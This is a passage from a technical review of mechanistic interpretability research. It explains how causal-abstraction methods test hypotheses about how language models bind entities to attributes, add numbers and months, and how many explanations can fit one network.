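The study also covers the choice between "he" and "she" and sentences such as "I know what she saw", where the object has moved away from its verb. Not every language has all three constructions. Directions from one language worked significantly better in other languages than two controls did, one that paired the sentences with unrelated words and one that tried the direction on a different construction. The directions transferred best between languages with similar grammar. They didn't transfer significantly better or worse in larger models than in smaller ones.

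In the one model whose training data was public, the amount of training text in a language didn't explain the pattern well. Languages that were good sources of directions also tended to respond well to directions from other languages, and these were usually the languages most similar to the others. These comparisons involve only 7 to 13 languages, so they are suggestive at best.

The experiments identify a direction that controls number or gender, but they don't identify the whole mechanism that uses it. Arabic, for example, has singular, plural, and a dual form for exactly two things. If a direction found in English worked less well in Arabic, the researchers could measure the drop, but DAS wouldn't show them how the model represents the dual.

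### Larger models and harder tasks

The models in these benchmarks have at most 8 billion parameters, but studies of how language models bind entities to attributes have used models with up to 72 billion, so size alone is no longer the main obstacle. The search still requires access to a model's activations and, for DAS, its gradients, so outside researchers can't run it on commercial models whose weights are secret.

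The behaviours tested are still very simple compared with what current models can do. In these studies, the answer is usually a word or a letter, the causal model has only a few variables, and most prompts follow templates. None of the experiments tests a causal model of how a language model writes an essay, plans a long task or decides what to do when its instructions conflict. For such behaviour, researchers would first need to work out what a swap should change, because there is no single correct word to compare with the model's output.

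Even the school science questions in MIB test less than they seem to. The causal model includes a variable for the position of the correct answer, but it treats finding that position as a single step and doesn't describe how the language model does it. A high score on these questions therefore supports a claim about how the language model turns its choice into a letter, but not about how it reasons about science.

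## How language models bind entities to attributes

Many harder tasks depend on entity binding, the simple ability to keep track of which attribute in a text belongs to which entity. Researchers have proposed a series of causal models of how language models do this, and harder tests have repeatedly shown that the latest one was incomplete.

Suppose a text describes a green square and a blue circle. A network that only registered the concepts green, blue, square and circle would represent this text the same way as one describing a blue square and a green circle. So a model of any world with more than one object needs some way to bind attributes to objects. Someone who finds a concept of health inside an AI also needs to know how the AI binds that concept to a particular patient.

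A language model can store facts from its training, such as Paris being the capital of France, in its weights. But a new text can pair any name with any country, so the model has to represent that pairing in its activations, where researchers can intervene on it.

### Binding IDs

*How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) uses prompts that say Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand, then ask which city one of them lives in. The paper's hypothesis is that the model attaches the same abstract label, called a binding ID, to both members of each pair. Alice and France get label 0, and Bob and Thailand get label 1. To answer a question about Bob, the model would find the country with Bob's label.

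If this is right, the activations at "France" should contain only the country and its label. Replacing them with the activations at "Spain", the first country in another prompt, should make the model answer that Alice lives in Madrid, without affecting its answer about Bob. Feng and Steinhardt call this property factorizability. They tested it mainly on LLaMA-30B by replacing one token's activations in every layer and freezing those at the other tokens. The model's answers changed as predicted. When they replaced the activations for both the name and the country, the model answered correctly about the new name and had almost no preference between countries for the old name.

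The hypothesis also predicts position independence, meaning that the model matches labels regardless of where the words are. The models in the study use rotary position embeddings, which add information about position whenever attention compares two tokens, so a researcher can change a token's apparent position without changing its activations. Feng and Steinhardt gradually shifted the apparent positions of the two names until they had traded places, and this had almost no effect on the answers. Moving the countries had a small effect, which favoured the later country regardless of the name in the question.

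Feng and Steinhardt then proposed a simple form for the label. The activations at entity e and attribute a in pair k are

entity: f_E(e) + b_E(k)

attribute: f_A(a) + b_A(k)

The f vectors represent the word, and the b vectors represent the label. Nobody can observe a b vector directly, but averaging over 500 samples gives an estimate of the difference between two of them. The average activation at the second country minus the average at the first is approximately b_A(1) − b_A(0), because the effects of the particular countries cancel out. Adding this difference at the first country and subtracting it at the second switches their labels, so the model should place Alice in Bangkok. Switching the labels of the names should have the same effect, and switching both should restore the original answers.

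| Labels switched | Correct about first name | Correct about second name |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries | 0% | 3% |
| Names | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

"Correct" means correct according to the original text. The last row is the most convincing, because two edits that merely disrupted the model would probably not cancel each other out. Random vectors of the same length had no effect.

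The labels also worked across topics. In a test with three pairs, where guessing gives 33% accuracy, label differences from the same task gave 88%. Differences from a task about people's favourite foods gave 80%, and differences from a task about coloured shapes gave 71%. The edits became more effective as models got larger.

LLaMA-65B also used the labels in later reasoning steps. In one test, it had to infer that Elizabeth lives in Paris and then use a separate statement about which colour the person in Paris likes. Its accuracy was 73% for the first person and 79% for the second. Switching one set of labels reduced both figures to between 24% and 28%, and switching both sets brought them back to 71% and 77%.

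But Feng and Steinhardt found an exception in a multiple-choice task, where the model had to remember whether the letter A or C stood for "Negative". Copying activations from the ends of the option words reversed almost all its answers, even though those words were the same in both prompts. Binding IDs can't explain this, because the copy didn't change the words or their labels. The model had apparently stored the letter directly with the option.

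### The ordering direction

In these experiments, label 0 always belonged to the first pair and label 1 to the second, so a binding ID could record a pair's place in the list. The test of position independence doesn't rule this out, because it moved the activations only after the model had computed them from text in the original order.

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found a direction in the middle-layer activations of Llama2-7B that arranges boxes in the order a text mentions them. They gave the model texts that described seven boxes, beginning, for example, "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", and ended with a question about the contents of one box. They then collected the activations at the name of that box and looked for the directions along which those activations varied most.

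They then moved the activation for the first box along this direction in equal steps. The first step changed the answer from "coffee" to "stone", the second object in the list, and the next five gave "map", "map", "string", "watch" and "meat". These answers followed the order of the list except for the second "map", since the fourth object was a coat. Dai and colleagues attribute such errors to the model representing order as a continuous range, so that a fixed step can fall short of the next box or skip it.

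This direction mostly encodes order and carries little information about whether two things are related. When the researchers put filler phrases of different lengths before the list, the values along the direction closely followed the order of the boxes but had almost no correlation with the amount of filler, so they don't simply reflect the number of tokens. The order also remained when the researchers rewrote the texts so that the objects were scattered around instead of in the boxes.

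A model can still use order for binding, since the first object in a normal list goes with the first box. But Dai and colleagues only asked which object was in a given box. They note that they did not test the reverse question, which box holds a given object, and a later study found that the direction of the question matters a great deal.

### Lookbacks and characters' beliefs

Neither study explained how a model gets from an order label to an answer. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) proposed a mechanism called a lookback. The model makes two copies of a reference, such as "first character". One copy, the address, sits next to some stored information, the payload. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token. When the model needs the payload, attention matches the pointer to the address and brings the payload to the later token.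 This mechanism would be useful to learn because the model processes the story before it reaches the question.

They tested the idea on stories in which Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla then fills a cup with coffee. Neither sees what the other does, so if the question is what Bob believes the cup contains, the right answer is "unknown". In their causal model, the answer takes two lookbacks:

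1. The character and the object in the question each have an order label. The model uses these labels to find the order label of the matching drink.
2. The model uses the drink's order label to find the drink itself.

An interchange intervention on the last token separates these steps. In the base input, the answer is "coffee", the second drink. The source input reverses the order of the characters and objects and uses new drinks, so its answer is "tea", the first drink. If the last token already holds the answer, copying its state from the source run into the base run should produce "tea". If it only holds a pointer to the first drink, the same copy should produce "beer", the first drink in the base input.

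Llama-3-70B answered "beer" after swaps at layers 34 to 52, and "tea" after swaps beyond layer 56. The "beer" answer is the strongest evidence for the lookback because it is wrong for both inputs. The result held for patching the whole state and for patching a learned subspace.

The researchers also added sentences saying whether one character could see the other. If Bob could see Carla, his belief about the cup should change from "unknown" to "coffee". Copying only the visibility sentence's activations produced this change in layers 10 to 23, and copying only those of the question and answer tokens produced it after layer 31. In layers 24 to 31, neither worked alone, but copying both did. A lookback explains well why both were needed, because copying only one side would leave an address and a pointer that don't match.

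The prompts told the models the rules, including that a character forms a belief only by doing something or seeing it happen. The results are therefore better evidence about how a model applies these rules than about whether it understands beliefs without being told them. Each experiment used 80 examples that the model answered correctly, each with two characters and two objects. Prakash and colleagues also report results for Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-405B, so the tests cover very large models but not longer stories.

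### Three ways to find the answer

Up to this point, the main causal model was positional: find the place of the queried item in the list, then return whatever is at that place. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, compared it with two alternatives on lists of up to 20 groups. Each of the three causal models has one intermediate variable:

- **Positional:** the variable holds the place of the group in the list, such as "second".
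- **Lexical:** the variable holds the word in the question, and the model returns whatever goes with that word.
- **Reflexive:** the variable is a pointer to the answer word itself, and the model returns that word if it is in the text.

All three give the right answer to any ordinary question. The paper's example separates them with these two inputs:

- **Base:** Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. The question is what Tim loves.
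- **Source:** Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. The question is what Ann loves.

The researchers copied the whole residual stream vector at the last token from the source to the base, just before the layer where the model retrieves the answer.

| What the copied vector supplies | Value from the source | Answer on the base |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Second group | Jam |
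| Word in the question | Ann | Ale |
| Pointer to the answer | Pie | Pie |
| Nothing the model uses | None | Tea |

One swap therefore tests all three causal models. However, "pie" is ambiguous because it is also the answer to the source question, so the vector could contain the answer itself rather than a pointer to it.

To check, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the source so that Ann loves cod, a word that doesn't appear in the base. If the vector held the answer itself, swapping it in should make the model answer "cod", whereas a pointer to "cod" would match nothing in the base. The model didn't answer "cod" after this swap, but it did when the researchers made the same swap one layer later, after retrieval had begun. The model could therefore give an answer that wasn't in the text, so the earlier vector must have held a pointer.

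The transformers in these studies need something like a pointer from a word to itself because their attention can't reach later words. In "Tim loves tea", the position for "Tim" can't collect information about tea, so a model asked who loves tea can't search for a "Tim" that has "tea" attached. The position for "tea" comes later, so it can store a pointer to "Tim", which the model retrieves when "tea" appears again in the question.

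Attention-blocking experiments support this explanation. When the answer came first in its group, preventing the queried word in the question from attending to its earlier appearance and the token right after it reduced accuracy to 6%. When the lexical route was available, accuracy was still 90% after the researchers blocked attention from the queried word to every entity in the list. The lexical signal can come from the question alone, whereas the reflexive signal has to come from the list.

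### What happens in the middle of a list

The study tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families. It tested all nine on two tasks, one about objects in boxes and one about musicians, and tested Gemma-2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B on all ten tasks. Most groups contained three entities, as in "John performed rock music on the piano", and any of the three could be the answer to the question.

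With 20 groups, the positional signal controlled the answer when it pointed to the start or end of the list, but it accounted for only about 20% of answers when it pointed to the middle. Many of the other answers followed the lexical or reflexive signal. The reflexive signal mattered most when the answer was the first entity in its group, and the lexical signal mattered most when the answer was the last. The model used both when the answer was a middle entity.

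The answers that matched none of the three predictions clustered around the group that the positional signal indicated, which suggests that the model represented position only roughly. For instance, a signal for the tenth group might produce an entity from the ninth or eleventh. A probe for group position also made more mistakes in the middle of the list than at the ends.

Longer lists contain more text, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded the shorter ones with irrelevant sentences to the length of a 20-group list. The positional signal still depended mainly on the number of groups. The pattern also held under random changes to the wording.

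The swap makes the three signals disagree, whereas in ordinary text they all point to the same group. The 20% figure therefore doesn't mean that the model ignores position on 80% of normal questions. When the researchers made the positional signal agree with one of the others, the model consistently gave the answer both signals pointed to. When they removed the words that the lexical and reflexive signals depend on, the model relied on the positional signal, which is imprecise.

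### Weighing the three signals

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then built one causal model with all three variables, following an approach that Pîslar and colleagues had developed for combining causal models. It gives each group i a score:

Y(i) = w_pos × N(i; p, σ(p)²) + w_lex(l) × 1[i = l] + w_ref(r) × 1[i = r]

Here p, l and r are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to. N is a bell curve centred on p, so it also raises the scores of nearby groups. Its width, σ, is a quadratic function of p, so the positional signal can be sharp at the ends of the list and blurred in the middle. Each bracket equals 1 for the group its signal points to and 0 for all others. The lexical and reflexive weights can vary with that group's position. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities.

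In a made-up list of 20 groups, suppose the positional signal points to group 10 with σ = 2 and a weight of 10, the lexical signal to group 4 with a weight of 3, and the reflexive signal to group 16 with a weight of 2. Group 4 then gets about 30% of the probability, and groups 10 and 16 get about 11% each. Groups 8 to 12 together get 37%, so the blurred positional signal has a large influence here even though it rarely picks out the exact group.

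To fit the weights, the researchers ran 150 swaps for each of the 8,000 possible combinations of p, l and r and averaged the model's output probabilities. They used 70% of the combinations for training and split the rest between validation and testing. The score is one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so it is 1 if the predicted and actual probabilities are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. These are the results for Gemma-2 2B on the music task:

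| Causal model | Answer first in group | Answer second | Answer third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three signals | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All three, exact position | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Without lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without positional | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Blurred position only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
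| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The combined model averaged 0.95. The older model, which puts all the probability on one exact position, averaged 0.44, worse than treating every group as equally likely. Much of that failure comes from using an exact position, since blurred position alone scored between 0.69 and 0.84, though this is still below the combined model. The ablations also fit the explanation of the reflexive signal well. Removing the reflexive signal lowered the score most when the answer came first in its group and very little when it came last. Removing the lexical signal had the opposite pattern.

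The 95% agreement is impressive, but it compares probabilities averaged over many swaps, which hides differences between examples with the same p, l and r. It is therefore not the share of individual answers that the causal model gets right. The score also covers only the entities in the list, and giving them all equal probability would still score about 0.5. The causal model did nearly as well on a sports task and in Qwen2.5-7B, where its scores ranged from 0.92 to 0.95.

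The formula also leaves out interactions the researchers observed between the signals, because it only adds the three terms. The lexical signal became stronger when it pointed near the positional signal and weaker when it pointed near the reflexive one.

The balance between the signals also changed in longer texts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences between the groups in the box task, up to a total of about 10,000 tokens. In Gemma-2 2B, the lexical signal weakened as the text grew, and the positional signal became very blurred for groups in the first half, except the first. The researchers suggest this could explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

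### The mix depends on the architecture

Gur-Arieh and colleagues described their results as pointing to a universal strategy, but all nine of their models used rotary position embeddings in the same way in every layer. Many newer models don't do this, and some use these embeddings only in layers where attention is limited to nearby tokens, not in layers that can attend to the whole text.

In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) ran the same kind of swap on 22 models, again with 20 groups. Position had the largest share of the three signals in all 13 standard models. In all nine models that vary the embeddings across layers, either the lexical or the reflexive signal had the largest share. Position accounted for 65% of the answers that matched one of the three signals in Qwen2.5-72B, but only 22% in Gemma-4 2B.

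These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared small models that another group had trained identically except for their attention and position embeddings. Limiting attention to nearby tokens in some layers did not reduce the ratio of positional to other answers. Also removing the position embeddings from the remaining layers cut the ratio to about half the standard model's, from 0.30 to 0.14 at one stage of training and from 0.26 to 0.13 at another.

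The same three variables therefore still describe the newer models, but with different weights. The models' behaviour also reflects this difference. According to Enouen and Galhotra, models with the newer design are better at retrieving several relevant items from a long text, but worse at telling apart items with similar keys.

### How binding mechanisms emerge in training

A network could also learn to answer binding questions without abstract labels, by memorising which words tend to play which role. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch to find out when they learn to use abstract labels instead.

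In Li and Webb's main task, the network has to continue a pattern. After "dog, cat, cat", for example, it should continue "sun, moon" with "moon", because the last two items match. After "dog, cat, dog", it should answer "sun". The tokens are arbitrary. Much like Feng and Steinhardt, Li and Webb averaged the activations for each pattern, then subtracted one average from the activations on a prompt and added the other. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the network then gives the answer for the other pattern. A high flip rate means the network uses a representation of the pattern that doesn't depend on the particular tokens.

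| What varied in the training data | Flip rate with less variety | Flip rate with more variety |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | Near 0% with 200 | 100% with 100,000 |
| Size of vocabulary | 0% with 50 tokens | Close to 100% with 500 |
| Number of patterns | 5% with 2 | 95% with 10 |
| Tokens that always play the same role | Near 0% if all do | 98% if none do |

The result for the number of examples is unsurprising, because networks trained on only 200 examples didn't do well on new ones. The last row is more interesting because its networks were all nearly perfect on new examples of the usual kind, yet those that had seen each token in only one role mostly lacked the abstract representation. When Li and Webb reversed the roles, networks with a 100-token vocabulary and fully fixed roles failed, while networks with larger vocabularies succeeded.

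The mechanism can also change after accuracy levels off. With small vocabularies, the networks first learned a method based on simple token statistics, and the flip rate rose sharply only after much more training. A two-layer transformer seemed to skip this stage. With 50 tokens, its flip rate was already 96% when its accuracy levelled off, compared with 0% for a 12-layer transformer at the same point.

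Li and Webb then tested binding directly, with inputs such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall". Switching the average activations for the first and second pairs changed the answer on every prompt when the training tokens had no fixed roles, but on only 44% of prompts when every token had a fixed role. With a vocabulary of five, the switch changed the answer 23% of the time.

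The architecture made surprisingly little difference. A plain network without attention also reached a flip rate of 100%, both on the patterns and on binding. This doesn't conflict with Enouen and Galhotra's results, because an architecture can affect which signals a model relies on most without being necessary for abstract binding. But these were small networks with only two pairs to bind, so the experiment can't show what determines how much a model relies on position compared with the other signals in a long list.

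### From two entities to twenty

The early evidence for the positional model was sound but limited. In the stories about Bob and Carla, if the language model had used a lexical pointer to Carla and her cup, it would still have answered "coffee". It answered "beer", so the order of the drinks did control the answer.

A list of two groups has no middle, and a list of three has only one group that isn't at an end. In a list of 20, 18 groups lie between the first and the last, and the positional model breaks down on those middle groups. More examples with two or three groups would have made the model look better supported without exposing the problem. There were already some signs of trouble in lists of seven. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that, in earlier studies, a positional mechanism predicted behaviour only loosely at that length.

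The combined model could also fail on other texts, because it has been tested only on texts where each entity appears in one group and every group has the same structure. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) studies passages with several relations per entity and proposes that models arrange this information in a rough grid, indexed by entity and relation. *Slot Machines* (2026) finds that a single token can carry information about both the current entity and the previous one, although the tested models made only limited use of the information about the previous entity.

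The facts in these lists also never change. In *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) measured how many pairs small models can recall and pointed out that even good recall doesn't establish that a model maintains a world model. If someone moves the coffee from Box Z to Box M, the model has to replace the old binding, which none of the list experiments required.

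## Revising a causal model that fits only part of the behaviour

The positional model of entity binding works at the ends of a list and fails in the middle, but an average over all positions would hide this. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ask whether an IIA of 70% means an analysis is mostly right or the causal model is completely misleading, which we can't tell from the score alone.

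Suppose a researcher takes 100 inputs and tries all 9,900 swaps between two different inputs. In network A, the causal model is right for 84 of the inputs, and every swap involving any of the other 16 fails. In network B, swaps fail at random.

| Inputs in the swap | Swaps | Successes in A | Successes in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both among the 84 | 6,972 | 6,972 (100%) | 4,910 (70%) |
| At least one among the 16 | 2,928 | 0 (0%) | 2,062 (70%) |
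| All | 9,900 | 6,972 (70%) | 6,972 (70%) |

For network A, the researcher already has a causal model that is accurate on 84% of the inputs and needs to find out how the rest differ. For network B, the causal model may not be reliable on any kind of input.

### Why a score might be 70%

The easiest explanation to check is that the network makes mistakes. The researcher can leave out the inputs the network answers wrongly and rescore the remaining swaps. If IIA rises to nearly 100%, the causal model was probably fine.

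A poor search is harder to rule out, because the researcher can run DAS again from other starting points, at other sites or with more dimensions and still miss an alignment that exists. A more detailed causal model sometimes helps, as the both-equalities model did when DAS fell short on the left-equality model.

If the score stays at 70%, the failures are the best evidence for how to revise the causal model. If they cluster on one kind of input, the causal model may be right about the others. If the network's unexpected answers match the predictions of a rival causal model, as many did in the binding experiments, the rival is probably at least part of the explanation.

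### Different causal models for different inputs

The early studies of BERT looked for the largest group of inputs on which every swap worked. Pîslar and colleagues consider this too rigid, because a single failed swap counts as total failure. Their method instead divides the inputs among several causal models.

One experiment fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10, until it made no mistakes. Each candidate causal model had one intermediate variable, which held either one of the three numbers, the sum of two of them, or the total. Up to layer 4, DAS could find each number separately, and by layer 11 it could find only the total. Between those layers, the candidates whose variable held one number or the sum of two fit only partly. X + Y fit better than the other two pairs, probably because GPT-2 can attend to X when it processes Y but not to Z, which comes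 later.

The candidate that held the total scored 100% in every layer, but it reveals nothing about how GPT-2 adds. Pîslar and colleagues call it the trivial model. Their method works as follows:

1. For each candidate, use DAS to find a subspace for its variable.
2. For every pair of inputs, swap in both directions. The pair scores 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on how many of the two swaps succeed.
3. Choose a minimum IIA, such as 95%.
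4. For each candidate, rank the inputs by how often their swaps succeed. Add them to a group in that order for as long as the group's IIA stays at or above the minimum.
5. Assign the largest group to its candidate, remove those inputs, and repeat with the rest.
6. Assign any leftover inputs to the trivial model.

The strength of the combined model is the share of inputs that it explains with a non-trivial candidate:

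strength = 1 − (inputs left to the trivial model) / (all inputs)

A researcher can raise a causal model's IIA by applying it to fewer inputs, and this measure shows the cost of doing so.

The clearest results come from a second task with 64 possible inputs, in which GPT-2 evaluates expressions such as NOT (NOT X AND Y). One candidate has a variable for X, and another has a variable for X after applying any NOT directly in front of it. With the minimum IIA at 100%, neither covered more than half of the inputs alone, but together they covered 75%. Another pair covered 88% together, though each covered less than half alone. When the minimum was 80%, every candidate covered all the inputs alone, so an IIA of 80% on this task is very weak evidence that a particular candidate is right.

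Some of the improvement may come from the freedom to choose groups, because the method forms the groups using the same swaps it scores. A list of which inputs go with which causal model also explains little unless someone can say what the inputs in each group have in common.

### Sorting inputs by whether swaps work

*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) starts with a single causal model and tries to find out what its successes have in common. It has four steps:

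1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find an alignment map for the causal model, using DAS or whole-state patching, for example.
3. Connect two inputs if the swaps between them succeed in both directions, then search for a large group, or bucket, in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected.
4. Train a classifier to predict an input's bucket from its features, and test the classifier on new inputs.

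The researchers tried this on a GPT-2 Small that they had fine-tuned to evaluate (P and Q) or R, where P, Q and R each compare two tokens. They started with a causal model that contained only the final answer. At one site in layer 7, it had an IIA of about 78%. Sorting the inputs produced two buckets, one in which "P and Q" was always false and one in which it was always true.

This is what we would expect if the site held only R. There are eight combinations of P, Q and R, and so 64 pairs of a base and a source:

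| "P and Q" in the two inputs | Swaps | Successes if the site holds only R |
|---|---|---|
| False in both | 36 | 36 (100%) |
| True in both | 4 | 4 (100%) |
| True in one, false in the other | 24 | 12 (50%) |

The average is 81%, close to the measured score. The first row is informative, because R alone determines the answer when "P and Q" is false. But the perfect score in the second row is uninformative, because the answer is always True for those inputs and no swap should change it.

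The researchers then made "P and Q" a variable and applied the method to an earlier site where this variable fit only partly. This separated out P and gave them the full causal model, (P and Q) or R. GPT-2 did not use the equivalent formula, (P or R) and (Q or R). Recognising what the buckets had in common was easier here than it would be in most tasks, because the researchers already knew which comparisons mattered.

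On entity binding in Gemma-2 2B with lists of ten groups, only 24% of pairs were connected under the positional model. The method put questions about the first three groups and the last one in the successful bucket, without anyone plotting the results by position. When a classifier used only position to select new inputs, the positional model's IIA on them was 90%. A classifier that used sparse autoencoder features raised this to 98%, so something besides position also affects whether the positional model works.

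The third test is less convincing. The researchers used multi-task DAS to find a subspace for a city's language in Llama-3.1 8B, but IIA was only 14.3%. The successful buckets were mainly English-speaking cities and Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of around 98%. Swapping two English-speaking cities shouldn't change the language, however, so a subspace that did nothing would produce similar buckets.

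### The clock and the pizza

Sometimes the causal model's whole algorithm is wrong, and it won't fit however the inputs are divided. Small networks that do modular addition are a well-known example. In addition modulo 59, numbers wrap round to 0 after 58, as hours do on a clock.

Earlier researchers had found a network that places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, described a rival algorithm that uses the same circle. It takes the midpoint between the two numbers and reads the answer from the "slice" that contains it. If w sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle, the two algorithms give a possible answer c these scores:

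clock: cos( w(a + b − c) )

pizza: |cos( w(a − b)/2 )| × cos( w(a + b − c) )

Both scores normally peak at the correct answer, but the size of the pizza score also depends on the distance between a and b. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre even though their sums are different. A network can compensate by using several circles with different spacings.

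Zhong and colleagues compared a standard transformer with one that gave equal attention to every token. In the equal-attention network, they isolated one circle at a time and found that the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the outputs, while the clock formula explained 75%. If they had tested only the clock formula, 75% might have looked like decent support for it. They also measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much confidence varied among pairs of numbers the same distance apart. The pizza formula predicts a low value. The equal-attention network scored 0.17 and the standard transformer scored 0.85.

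Later work suggests that the two networks have more in common than this. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from several remainders. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained. They grouped first-layer neurons that used the same circle and found that each group's activations formed a filled disc in both networks, whereas adding angles would have produced a ring. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally. The differences Zhong and colleagues measured are real, but they were apparently not enough to show that the networks used different algorithms.

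### How Llama adds months

Llama-3.1 8B also arranges the months in a circle, but *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that it answers "What month is six months after August?" by ordinary addition rather than by moving around that circle. Llama treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February.

DAS found a subspace for the answer after layer 18 with an IIA of 100%, but this result fits both explanations because the subspace could hold either the month ("February") or the sum ("14"). Swaps between questions about months can't easily separate the two, so the researchers copied the subspace into ordinary addition prompts. "Two months after January" and "three months after December" are both March, so a subspace that held only the month should have the same effect in both cases. Instead, the effects differed with the sums, 3 and 15. Llama output the predicted sum in over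 60% of swaps, counting answers exactly 100 too high, and never output a month.

The reverse swap also worked. Copying from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made Llama answer "February", and such swaps succeeded about as often as Llama normally answers questions about months correctly. Probes also gave evidence against the circle, because they couldn't reliably find a circular arrangement of the answers until layers 22 to 25, well after Llama had computed the sum.

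The swaps also help explain Llama's mistakes. When Llama gave the wrong month, as it did for twenty months after October, copying its activations into an addition prompt still produced the correct sum in 63% of cases, so it had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum to a month. A researcher who kept only correctly answered inputs, as in the bucketing method, would have missed this.

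The researchers traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18's feed-forward network. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, and the questions about months, weekdays and hours relied on largely the same neurons. The study covers only one language model, Llama, and doesn't explain how the model turns a sum of 14 into February.

### Where the hypotheses come from

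In nearly all of these studies, a person had to think of the right causal model before anyone could test it. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* proves that, under certain assumptions, an existing algorithm can instead learn a causal abstraction from the low-level system. The evidence so far comes mainly from simulations in which the right abstraction was known. The paper also applies the algorithm to a network that does arithmetic, but evaluates those results only qualitatively.

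Language models can also propose hypotheses, though the systems tested so far mostly suggest what individual components do rather than full causal models with variables and rules. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 that analysed components from six published studies. In each round, the agent proposed three to five hypotheses and chose experiments to test them, including interchange interventions. Its explanations were competitive with those of human experts, but so were the explanations Claude gave in response to a single request that included a fixed set of experimental results.

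Agreement with published work is a weak test, though, because Claude could recall the components and their roles from at least one of the studies. The published explanations could also be wrong. Haklay and colleagues checked one attention head that was said to attend to the previous token, and across 150 texts that token received the most attention only 42% of the time.

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, reduced the risk of memorisation by using 84 small transformers with known internal programs. The best agents chose the right category for 79% of components and correctly described the overall task for 83% of the transformers. The stronger models nearly always based their hypotheses on what they had observed, but had more trouble designing experiments that tested the whole hypothesis and writing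 code that ran.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained 8 of 10 components of an addition mechanism in Llama-3 8B, while Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly explained only one. Gemini often treated activations that only correlated with the answer as causes of it. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, performed a causal intervention in only 15 of 31 cases when it had no prescribed procedure to follow.

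*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) automated more of the process, from hypothesis to experiment to revision. One of the system's hypotheses concerned prompts about a person with a false belief, such as James, who thinks the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles. In Pythia-1B, switching off one attention head cut accuracy on what the person believes from 86% to 34%. Switching off three other heads cut accuracy on the real facts from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on beliefs to 100%.

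The second result doesn't require a special mechanism for beliefs, because a model that repeated the place named in the prompt would show much the same pattern. To tell these explanations apart, the system would need to propose a causal model with separate variables for the fact and the belief, and predict the answer after swapping each one.

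## When many causal models fit the same network

In the experiments so far, researchers compared a few causal models and kept whichever scored best. This works only if the wrong ones score badly. But on very small networks, where a computer can check every possible explanation, a great many score 100%. According to a 2025 theorem, almost any causal model of a task fits almost any network that performs it if the alignment map can be arbitrarily complicated.

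### Counting every explanation

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks on logic gates. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is True when exactly one of two inputs is True. Many formulas compute XOR. For example, "either input, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first" always give the same answer but have different intermediate steps. The researchers list 56 formulas that are at most three steps deep.

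For this network, they took two candidate formulas and tried every way of assigning the intermediate steps to groups of neurons. They counted an assignment only if its IIA was 100%, and left out any that a larger assignment already covered. That left 159 assignments, including some for each formula, so they couldn't determine from the test which formula the network used or where in the network it was.

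Working in the other direction also produced many explanations. They first searched for circuits, which are parts of the network that give the right answers on their own, and then labelled each neuron in a circuit with a logic gate that matched its activity. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 valid labellings each, or 45,543 explanations in total.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect assignment, and none had exactly one labelled circuit.

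Some of these explanations may not really be rivals. Suppose the first hidden layer of an XOR network holds "either", "both" and a copy of the first input, and the second layer uses these to work out "first only" and "second only":

| Inputs | Either | Both | First input | First only | Second only | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | False |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | True |
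| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | True |
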